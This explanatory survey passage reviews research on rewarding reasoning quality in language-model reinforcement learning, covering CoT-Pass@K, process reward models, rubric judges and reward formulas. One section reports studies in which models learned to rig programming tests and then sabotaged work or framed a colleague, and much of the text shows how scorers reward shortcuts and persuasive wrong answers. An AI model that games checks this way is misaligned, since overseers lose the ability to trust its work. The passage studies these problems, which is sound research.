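Researchers often measure progress with pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled answers to a problem is right. Wen and colleagues responded to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that models before reinforcement learning catch up with trained ones on this measure as $K$ grows, and then overtake them. This suggested that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. But when $K$ is large, a model also has many chances to guess the right answer. Someone picking answers to an AIME problem at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

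Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for the written reasoning. It is the probability that at least one of $K$ samples has both a right answer and sound reasoning. If a model produces $G$ samples for a problem and $D$ of them meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ samples drawn from the $G$ include none of the $D$ good ones. Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of $D$.

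The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on the new measure at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they were published after the cutoff for the original model's training data. The trained model's lead was smaller on two easier sets of mathematics problems, and it had no lead on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

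These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that checked each solution three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks or all three. They argue that the chance of a flawed solution passing every check falls exponentially with the number of checks, but this is true only if the judge's errors are independent. A model that checks the same text three times is likely to miss the same mistake each time.

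They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand, concentrating on problems where the original model had sometimes reached the right answer but the judge had rejected all of its reasoning. They agreed with the judge. In one problem about a rhombus, the model had assumed it was a square and placed its centre at the wrong point, but still reached the correct answer of 480. These checks support the judge's rejections but reveal less about the flawed solutions it accepted, and they gave no overall rate of agreement between the judge and human markers. Wen and colleagues offer a more cautious interpretation of the improvement, that the model learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find an error.

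Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and checked the reasoning along the way. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps, as the theorem predicts, but slowly. In the 2025 version of the paper, they noted that on hard questions the rate of right answers rose faster than the share of those answers with sound reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question in that group, only about 70% of the right answers had sound reasoning.

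Training on a question stops when every rollout in its group is right, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Wen and colleagues concede that an outcome reward alone may be unable to remove the flaws that remain in the reasoning.

Luck is also unlikely to explain the right answers that unsound rollouts still reach. If the model almost always gets a question right, its unsound rollouts must almost always get it right too. Training has removed unreliable methods, leaving reliable ones such as a memorised answer or a rule of thumb that suits the question. Some of the flaws may be harmless, since the judge was told to count missing steps and incomplete justification as faults.

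A further test by Wen and colleagues supports a milder view of these flaws. They trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate solutions from different stages of the DAPO run. Copies trained on later solutions did better on AIME, even when the judge had marked those solutions as flawed. The later solutions had apparently improved in ways that a pass-or-fail verdict didn't capture.

The improvement also depends on the starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and further reinforcement learning produced no clear gain on AIME at large $K$, even on the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had already mastered most of what it could learn from a reward for right answers.

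*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that this kind of training changes the distribution of a model's final outputs but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. This is compatible with the AIME results, because a model could write sound solutions more often without getting better at recognising mistakes. But it weighs against the idea that rewarding right answers gives a model a deeper understanding of what makes reasoning sound.

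### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to test this.

The first, *causal importance of reasoning*, measures how far the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it then gives the same answer as it gave after the full reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability of that answer with nothing cut. The score is

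$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not. A score near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

The second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning*, is whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete every appearance of the answer in the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once from the reasoning alone. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing or by restating the question.

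Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises in areas such as logic, geometry and grid manipulation. Training generally raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. On a task that involves rotating and cropping a matrix, for instance, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan that never worked out the intermediate matrices.

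A control experiment confirmed that some of this reasoning was unnecessary. The team trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this version did about as well as the one that reasoned, finishing 5 percentage points ahead on average. Where at least one score was high, the version that reasoned finished 18 points ahead.

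Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The model's starting point also mattered. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first had the model imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, then trained it on outcomes as before. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy rose as well. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both scores without lowering accuracy.

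These results are mixed, since each measure held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks. Neither measure tests whether reasoning is sound. A correct explanation of an easy problem will score low on causal importance if the model could have answered without it, and a mistaken argument will score high if the model relies on it. But the results do show a problem with quality scores. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, a model could raise its score by writing better explanations without changing how it gets its answers.

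The findings of Yu and colleagues conflict less with those of Wen and colleagues than they may seem to. Wen and colleagues studied a model ten times larger, on competition problems that are very hard to answer without working through them, whereas many of the ReasoningGym tasks turned out to be solvable without any working. Outcome rewards seem to improve reasoning only where a model needs it to get the answer.

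### When rewarded cheating spreads

Some shortcuts amount to deliberate cheating, such as rigging the tests that check a program. Rewarding them can affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from its production training also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users.

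Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models consistently learned to cheat, but this did not always lead them to misbehave elsewhere. When the prompt described the available cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. In the runs where misbehaviour elsewhere was most common, it occurred in 4% to 6% of cases, averaged over six tests.

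The highest rates of misbehaviour came from models that had learned about the cheats beforehand. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, differing only in random seed, averaged 12.8% and 10.0%. Most of this misbehaviour came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other. Some of the increase may have had other causes, because this model also became slightly more likely to misbehave in a control run where cheating was impossible. In one setting, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less after it learned to cheat.

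This evidence concerns cheating that a model could recognise as cheating, which doesn't include reaching a right answer because arithmetic errors happen to cancel. Neither experiment tested whether rewarding solutions of that kind affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Models can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, a test environment where models can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the check, models first learned by imitating example solutions. They learned to cheat even when only 1% of the examples involved cheating, and later reinforcement learning amplified the habit and spread it more widely. How far the habit carries over may depend on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports that it was unexpectedly difficult to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models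 tend not to carry a cheating habit from one coding problem to another. When it trained models on examples of cheating instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised the habit much more readily than the Qwen 3 family.

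## How the quality of reasoning is estimated

A quality score should measure whether the reasoning before an answer is sound, but several of the scorers in use measure how likely the reasoning is to end in the right answer. The two measures usually agree, because valid steps lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. They differ on shortcuts and lucky errors, which are the cases a quality-scaled reward is meant to catch.

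### Validity and the chance of success

A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step given the problem and the steps before it, and the meaning of the score depends on the training labels. Lightman and colleagues had people judge each step, which is slow and expensive, so many later PRMs learn from labels that a program can generate.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the usual method. A model called the completer takes a solution up to some step and finishes it several times. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the steps so far count as correct. Testing every step of a 16-step solution with 8 continuations each would take 128 continuations. A binary search for the first error needs only about 32. It tests the halfway point, then searches the later half if that test passes and the earlier half if it fails.

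Counting a single success as enough is known as hard estimation, and soft estimation uses the share of successes instead. If $c_k$ is 1 when continuation $k$ of $K$ is right and 0 otherwise, the two labels are

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \max_k c_k.$$

Neither label depends on whether the step is valid. Suppose that in a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the longest option is right 95% of the time. If a solution opens with "C is the longest option, so the answer is C", every continuation answers C, so across the whole set 95% of such continuations are right. If a solution opens by setting up the correct equation, its continuations sometimes make algebra mistakes, and 90% are right. A PRM trained on soft labels has to predict them without seeing the answers, so it will score the shortcut at about 0.95 and the equation at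 about 0.90, although scores based on validity would be 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the equation.

Multiplying the outcome reward by this score almost doubles the shortcut's lead over the equation. With the outcome reward alone, the shortcut averages 0.95 and the equation 0.90. With the product, they average 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.81 (0.90 × 0.90). Hard labels would do a little better. At least one of eight continuations from the equation will almost always succeed, so the equation would score close to 1 and the two rewards would be about equal.

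In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe two other errors in labels from continuations: a wrong step gets a high label if the completer corrects the mistake, and a right step gets a low label if the completer makes a mistake later. Hard labels matched the human labels in Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset on only 61% to 67% of steps. More capable general-purpose completers, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, produced less accurate labels than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion, possibly because they corrected more of the wrong steps.

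Xie and colleagues then had a language model look for continuations that succeeded only by revising the step in question, and counted those as failures. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. But this correction does not catch shortcuts, because a continuation that follows a shortcut to the right answer never revises the shortcut.

Label quality affects how well the finished scorers perform. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none. Its main measure is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, which is low if either is low. Three published PRMs trained on uncorrected continuation labels averaged between 27 and 32 out of 100. Xie and colleagues' PRM went from 30 to 44 with the corrected labels, and to 57 when they also let it revise labels that strongly conflicted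 with its predictions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares sources of labels on the same benchmark. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, about 264,000 examples. Labels from a language model acting as judge came next, and continuation labels came last despite having the most data. Training on human labels also transferred best to harder problems, even though those labels covered only one set of competition problems.

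Some designs aim at the chance of success openly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The score for a solution with $T$ steps is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr).$$

This score has the same form as the one Lightman and colleagues used, but theirs multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Zhang and colleagues treat every training solution with a right answer as error-free, so the egg solution with two cancelling errors would count as a perfect example. That is reasonable for their purpose, replacing answer checking where no reference answers exist, but it makes the score unsuitable as a second check on answers that have already passed one.

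### How PRMs come to approve plausible mistakes

Even scorers meant to measure validity tend to be lenient. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) collected results on PRMBench, which tests whether a scorer can distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
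| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o, used as a judge | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM, accepts more than two thirds of wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs score plausible mistakes too highly, which fits the first four rows. GenPRM-7B instead rejects nearly half of the correct steps.

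The leniency of models that score reasoning steps has been traced to their training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a solution can contain many good steps before its first mistake. A scorer that accepted every step would therefore be right nearly three-quarters of the time. The usual training objective treats each step separately, so a model can do fairly well on it by tending to label fluent-sounding steps correct.

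Their alternative, PRISM, trains on pairs. Each pair has a correct step and a wrong one that could follow the same earlier steps, and the model learns to score the correct one higher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the score for a step and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher or nearly as high. Human labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team took a later step from the same solution and treated it as wrong at the current point. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for instance, the final root is a bad next step if the algebra that leads to it is still missing. These examples resemble miracle steps, so they suit the purpose well, but they could also teach a scorer to punish a solver who legitimately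 skips routine algebra.

PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% when the pairs were ordered from easy to hard, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from about 4% to 13%. Expanding the data while keeping the usual objective reduced acceptance of wrong steps only to 67.0%. Matched pairs contain as many wrong steps as right ones, so this result suggests that label imbalance is only part of the explanation and that learning to compare steps matters more.

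### Why false approvals do more harm than false rejections

Agrawal and colleagues defend this trade by showing what each kind of error does when a scorer picks one response out of many. Let $p$ be the share of good responses and $\alpha$ the share of bad ones that the scorer approves. If it approves all the good ones, and the choice among approved responses is random, then the chance of ending up with a good one approaches

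$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as the number of responses grows. With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 46%, and drawing more samples won't improve it. Suppose instead that the scorer approves no bad responses but rejects half of the good ones. Then any approved response is good, and 30 samples are enough to give a 99% chance of finding one.

Unlike picking, training changes what the model writes. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard formula for the policy that maximises reward while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three routes reach the right answer, two of them sound and one a shortcut, and raising a route's reward from 0 to 1 multiplies its probability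 before rescaling by 20.

| | Sound route A | Sound route B | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| No scoring errors | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| Scorer wrongly rejects A | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Scorer wrongly approves the shortcut | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Scorer wrongly rejects A and B | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If the scorer wrongly rejects one sound route, the model moves to the other. If it wrongly approves the shortcut, the quality score has no effect, and the model will favor the shortcut if it is more reliable or easier. False approvals also get worse over time, because training reinforces any mistake that the scorer regularly misses.

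The last row shows that false rejections do little harm only while some other sound solution still earns a reward. On a hard problem, the model may find one sound solution in hundreds of attempts, and rejecting it would discard the only useful example. Agrawal and colleagues' claim that false rejections do not directly harm the policy is therefore too strong. Their theorem covers selection, and their only reinforcement learning test, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had mixed results.

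### Rubric judges

A rubric judge scores the whole solution at once, so it can consider gaps between steps. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Gemini-2.5-Pro first writes a ten-point marking scheme for each problem. The scheme must list observable actions, such as stating why a division is allowed, and accept any valid method. A smaller model based on Qwen3-4B then reads the problem, the scheme and the solution, writes an analysis and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The researchers trained this model to match Gemini's scores, first by imitation and then with PPO, using a reward that fell as the gap between their scores grew.

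Once the small judge exists, each new problem needs only one Gemini call, for the marking scheme. The researchers estimate that having Gemini score every step of ten solutions would take about 200 calls. But the method can only cover problems that Gemini can solve, and the researchers discarded those where its answer disagreed with the reference answer.

One test measured how well the rubric judge could identify solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. It used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged solutions that are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed solutions that are flagged). The rubric judge scored 0.693. The ordinary Qwen3-4B, used as a verifier with a list of typical flaws in its prompt, scored 0.549, and the process reward model ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 0.381.

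This judge was the best of the three scorers, but the comparison doesn't show that rubrics were the reason. The judge had learned from Gemini and the other two had not, a confound the researchers acknowledge. A single PRM also can't represent all PRMs. The researchers set each scorer's cut-off at the value that gave the best result, which inflates the figures. For the rubric judge, that meant treating anything below full marks as flawed. Of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed, compared with 98.2% of those it scored 0. The score is therefore useful for sorting solutions, but a trainer who takes $q = 1$ to mean sound reasoning will be wrong about one time in six.

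In that work, the researchers also use Gemini to judge which solutions count as verified when they measure results. They checked its judgments against those of human annotators on 859 right answers.

| | Gemini: sound | Gemini: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: sound | 462 | 93 |
| Humans: flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini caught 97% of the flawed solutions, but of the 388 solutions it called flawed, the annotators judged 93 (24%) to be sound. Gemini is therefore too strict, and results that depend on it will understate how many solutions are sound. The paper reports 98.1% precision and takes this to mean that Gemini rarely calls a sound solution flawed, but that figure is the share of solutions Gemini called sound that the annotators also judged sound.

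*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler judge with no special training. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reads the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then scores the model's solution 1 if it is fully correct, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal flaws. The judge runs on two GPUs alongside training. A 120-billion-parameter judge on eight GPUs scored about 9.4 solutions a second, so scoring all 1,024 rollouts in a training step would take just under two minutes.

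Three annotators scored 500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B to the MATH-500 problems without knowing the judge's scores. The judge's score matched the majority of the annotators on 91.2% of the solutions, and on 94.6% of the 332 with right answers. These rates measure something easier than the F1 of 0.693 does. The annotators gave full marks to about 238 of the 332 solutions with right answers, so a judge that gave full marks to all 332 would have matched them 72% of the time. They found fatal flaws in only about 13 of the 332. The judge gave 10 of these a score of 0, two 0.5 and one full marks.

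The sample shows that the judge can apply a three-level scale to fairly easy problems much as people do. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate how often it approves fatally flawed reasoning, which is much more common on harder problems. Tan and colleagues found no sign that agreement between the judge and the annotators depended on length or on phrases that announce a check, though they say this does not rule out bias. They also took the sample from a model that had not yet trained against the judge. After such training, a model may write kinds of solutions the annotators never saw.

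### Proof verifiers and claim checkers

DeepSeek avoided learned scorers in *DeepSeek-R1* but trained one for proofs later the same year. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) pairs a model that writes proofs with a verifier that checks them for errors. Tan and colleagues adapted their three-level scale from the paper's strict grading standard.

A verifier can also be right for the wrong reason. It can give a bad proof the low grade it deserves while citing an error that isn't there, and a reward for matching the correct grade would reinforce that. DeepSeek therefore added *meta-verification*, a check on whether the verifier's criticisms are justified, and reports that it largely removed invented errors. The company also used more computation on verification to label new, harder proofs automatically, then trained the verifier on those labels. Meta-verification protects mainly against false rejections,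 because it examines the criticisms a verifier makes and not the errors it misses.

Other designs do not use a model to judge the reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* has the model state its reasoning as separate claims that a program can extract and test. In chess, the model lists candidate moves and makes claims about them, for example that a move captures a pawn, leads to a particular sequence of replies and gives Black an 87% chance of winning. The program checks these claims against the rules of the game and against Stockfish, a strong chess engine. It also checks that the chosen move has the highest claimed chance of winning. Each type of claim gets a score from 0 to 1, and the reasoning reward is the weighted average of these scores. For grade-school mathematics, the program checks the arithmetic and the consistency of the steps.

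These checks take little compute and are hard to dispute, but they need a source of truth for each type of claim. The researchers first had to train the model on 10,000 artificial examples so that the claims would appear in predictable places. The weights also shift during training towards the types of claim on which the model is doing worst, so the same solution can earn different scores at different times. The more basic problem is that a list of true claims need not form an argument, so a model could pass by recalling the engine's evaluation of a position without working anything out.

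A proof system can check whether one claim follows from another. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Lean on puzzles that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The model writes a case for each of the three verdicts. The case for "true" must include a Lean proof of the statement, and the case for "false" a proof of its negation. Lean's check rules out false approvals of the usual kind, but the puzzle can still be mistranslated from English into Lean, and even a flawless proof of a mistranslated statement is worthless. The case for "unknown" argues that neither proof is possible, so it includes no proof, and its reward depends only on the verdict and on consistency.

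### Scores from the model's own probabilities

The cheapest scorers use no judge at all. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, measure how much each step raises the model's confidence in the right answer. After each step, they append a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and compute the probability that the model would continue with the reference answer $Y$. The gain from step $k$ is

$$C_k = \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x, z_{<k}),$$

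where $z_{\le k}$ is the reasoning up to and including step $k$ and $z_{<k}$ is the reasoning before it. One version of the score is the share of steps with a positive gain. Another rewards each step according to the size of its gain. Both need a reference answer and an extra calculation per step, but no second model.

There is some evidence that the gains reflect the quality of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort right answers by whether their reasoning was coherent or spurious, and confidence rose at a larger share of steps in the coherent group. They also prove that the average gain is never negative for steps sampled from a model that has already seen the answer. To conclude that gains indicate sound reasoning, they assume that such a model will reason faithfully towards the answer. The model might instead construct a plausible excuse for the answer, and the proof would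 still hold.

A miracle step scores very well on this measure. In one of the paper's examples, the key step in a problem about a cubic equation has a gain of 4.83, so it made the right answer about 125 times as likely. A correct number that appears without justification after a failed derivation might raise the probability from 0.5% to 95%, a gain of 5.2. The gains for a whole solution add up to the difference between the model's final and initial confidence, whatever happened in between. The total therefore measures the chance of success, and only the pattern of gains can give any information about the reasoning. Counting the steps with positive gains reduces the problem, since a miracle step then counts no more than any other.

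Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, start from the idea that a good solution should help with other problems. They put the solution in the prompt as a worked example and measure whether the model then assigns a higher probability to good reference solutions of different problems. For a solution $r$ to a question $q$ (here a question, not a quality score), they define the *evidence gain* as

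$$\Delta(q,r) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(e_r \mid q, r, e_q) - \log \pi_\theta(e_r \mid e_q)\bigr],$$

where $e_q$ is another question, $e_r$ is its reference solution, and the average runs over a set of such pairs. A lucky guess should score badly, because nothing in it carries over to the next problem.

Mei and colleagues tested evidence gain on solutions with right answers, about 12,000 from one small model and 17,000 from another. DeepSeek-V3.2 had rated each solution from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between evidence gain and these ratings was 0.405 for one model and 0.444 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The model's confidence in its own solution correlated much less strongly with the ratings (0.129 and 0.178), as did agreement with the most common answer (0.079 and 0.109). Evidence gain still ranked many solutions in a different order from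 the ratings. The ratings covered redundancy as well as logic, so part of the correlation may reflect concise writing. The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so a solution could also score well just because its style was similar.

A shortcut that works on many problems might make a helpful worked example, though comparing against carefully reasoned references should limit this. The more immediate obstacle is computing time. Scoring about 12,000 solutions against 100 reference problems took around 80 hours on Nvidia H800 hardware, or 24 seconds per solution. At that rate, scoring the 1,024 rollouts in one of Tan and colleagues' training steps would take nearly seven hours. Mei and colleagues therefore never compute the score during training, and approximate its effect by placing worked examples in the prompts.

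## Ways of combining correctness with quality, and the incentive each creates

A quality score affects training only through the formula that combines it with the outcome reward. Similar-looking formulas can favour opposite behaviour, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. The simplest way to compare them is to work out which behaviour earns the highest average reward, because the model will learn that behaviour if training runs long enough.

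### One example, six rewards

Suppose a model has two ways of tackling a certain type of problem. A careful derivation reaches the right answer 60% of the time and has a quality score of 0.9. A shortcut reaches it 90% of the time and has a quality score of 0.3. Assume for now that each gets the same score whether its answer is right or wrong. With $p$ for the success rate and $w$ for the weight on quality, the average rewards are:

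| Reward | Average | Careful | Shortcut | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, $o$ | $p$ | 0.60 | 0.90 | Shortcut |
| Product, $o \times q$ | $pq$ | 0.54 | 0.27 | Careful |
| Same product, but $o = -1$ for a wrong answer | $(2p-1)q$ | 0.18 | 0.24 | Shortcut |
| Weighted sum, $o + wq$, with $w = 1$ | $p + wq$ | 1.50 | 1.20 | Careful |
| Bonus for right answers, $o(1 + wq)$, with $w = 1$ | $p(1+wq)$ | 1.14 | 1.17 | Shortcut |
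| Threshold, $o$ if $q \ge 0.5$ and 0 otherwise | $p$ or 0 | 0.60 | 0 | Careful |

The sum favours the careful derivation once $w$ exceeds 0.5. The bonus needs a weight above about 1.11.

In this example, a reward that favours careful work lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. A trainer might accept that because the shortcut will fail on other problems, or because people will rely on the reasoning as well as the answer. But when a shortcut is more reliable than sound reasoning, any formula in the table that favours sound reasoning will lower accuracy.

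### When the product favours care

With subscripts $c$ for careful and $s$ for shortcut, the product favours the careful derivation when $p_c q_c > p_s q_s$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{q_c}{q_s} > \frac{p_s}{p_c}.$$

The shortcut here is 1.5 times as reliable as the derivation, but the derivation's quality score is three times as high. This leaves some room for scoring errors, because the product of correctness and quality would still favour the derivation if the shortcut scored anything below 0.6.

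On harder problems, the product is less likely to favour the derivation. If the derivation succeeded only 25% of the time and the shortcut still succeeded 90% of the time, the product would be higher for the shortcut (0.27) than for the derivation (0.225). Ren and colleagues found that models take more shortcuts on hard problems, which is also where the product does least to discourage them.

The condition depends on the ratio between scores, so a scorer that gives everything fairly high marks is little help. With scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the product gives 0.54 for the derivation and 0.63 for the shortcut. Subtracting 0.6 from both scores would reverse the order, to 0.18 and 0.09, without changing the difference between the scores. A weighted sum depends on that difference, so raising or lowering all the scores equally wouldn't change the order.

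### Why −1 for a wrong answer causes trouble

Some trainers give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. For a plain outcome reward the choice hardly matters, because it only stretches and shifts the scale. Multiplying by a quality score makes it matter a great deal. If $o$ is still 1 or 0, the new product is

$$(2o - 1)\,q = 2oq - q,$$

which is twice the ordinary product minus the quality score. The model in effect pays a fee for quality on every rollout and gets it back twice over when the answer is right. On average, better reasoning raises this reward only if the model is right more than half the time. Below that, better reasoning lowers it.

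Multiplying correctness by quality can favour worse reasoning if wrong answers score −1 instead of 0. Suppose that, on a problem the model usually fails, a careful attempt succeeds 20% of the time with a quality score of 0.9, and a sloppy one succeeds 10% of the time with a score of 0.3. When wrong answers score 0, the average rewards are 0.18 for the careful attempt and 0.03 for the sloppy one. When they score −1, the averages are −0.54 and −0.24, so training favours the sloppy approach. Nonsense with a quality score of 0 would do better still, because its reward is always 0. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, since it shifts both averages by the same amount.

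The harm from this depends on the scores given to failed attempts. A careful derivation that ends in a wrong answer usually contains a mistake, and a scorer that notices it will lower the score and so reduce the penalty. In the original example, the derivation would overtake the shortcut if its failed attempts scored below 0.75 on average. But many scorers are lenient towards plausible mistakes, the kind that careful attempts tend to contain.

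An obvious fix is to give wrong answers a reward of $q - 1$, so that better reasoning brings a smaller penalty. Right answers still get $q$, so the reward in both cases is $o + q - 1$. This replaces the product with a weighted sum in which $w = 1$, minus a constant.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, deliberately apply a multiplier to both −1 and +1 rewards. Their score measures novelty rather than quality, and is high when a rollout would push the model's parameters in a different direction from the other rollouts in its group, especially the successful ones. The multiplier increases the reward for an unusual right answer and the penalty for an unusual wrong one, and the trainer caps the result at 3 in either direction. Liang and colleagues reason that a wrong answer resembling the right ones is probably a near miss and deserves a lighter penalty.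 A quality score in the same formula would give near misses the heaviest penalties.

### Sums, and payment for persuasive wrong answers

A weighted sum of correctness and quality rewards good reasoning even when the answer is wrong. This gives some guidance to a model that never solves a problem, but it also lets a model earn reward by making wrong answers convincing.

Suppose that on a hard problem an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and scores 0.6 for quality, because the gaps in its argument are visible, while a polished argument for a wrong answer scores 0.9. With $w = 1$, the sum gives the honest attempt an average reward of 0.8 and the polished one 0.9, whereas the product gives them 0.12 and 0.

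If $w$ is below 1, any right answer earns more than any wrong one, because a wrong answer can earn at most $w$. The same isn't true of average rewards. With $w = 0.8$, the polished argument still averages 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the honest attempt. The honest attempt averages more only when the weight is below about 0.67, whereas the earlier example needed a weight above 0.5.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a real case. The problem asks for the maximum of

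$$\frac{wx + xy + yz}{w^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

for positive numbers, which is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, or about 0.81. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4. Its argument used plausible inequalities and fitted together well, and a PRM gave it 0.736. Wrong answers averaged about 0.56 in their experiments.

The proposed solution is to subtract the average score of the wrong answers to a problem from each wrong answer's score. That average was 0.643 in this case, so the bonus fell to 0.093. Right answers keep their full scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.9% on MATH-500. Without the subtraction it scored 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% of a model trained on outcomes alone with the same number of rollouts. But on the 2023 AMC, another American competition, the model trained without the subtraction scored 54.0%, against 48.8% for outcomes alone.

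Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract a constant only from the wrong rollouts, which widens the gap between right and wrong answers and so changes the incentive. They describe the subtraction as a way of reducing noise that leaves the average update unchanged, but that would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every rollout. The changed incentive probably explains some of the improvement, since the raw scores consistently rewarded wrong answers.

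Adding scores together is safer when a program can check every part of the reward. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models to use software tools. The reward was 0 or 1 for correct formatting plus a score from −3 to 3 for the tool calls, based on how closely the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference. A correctly formatted response with entirely wrong calls gets −2, however well the model explains it.

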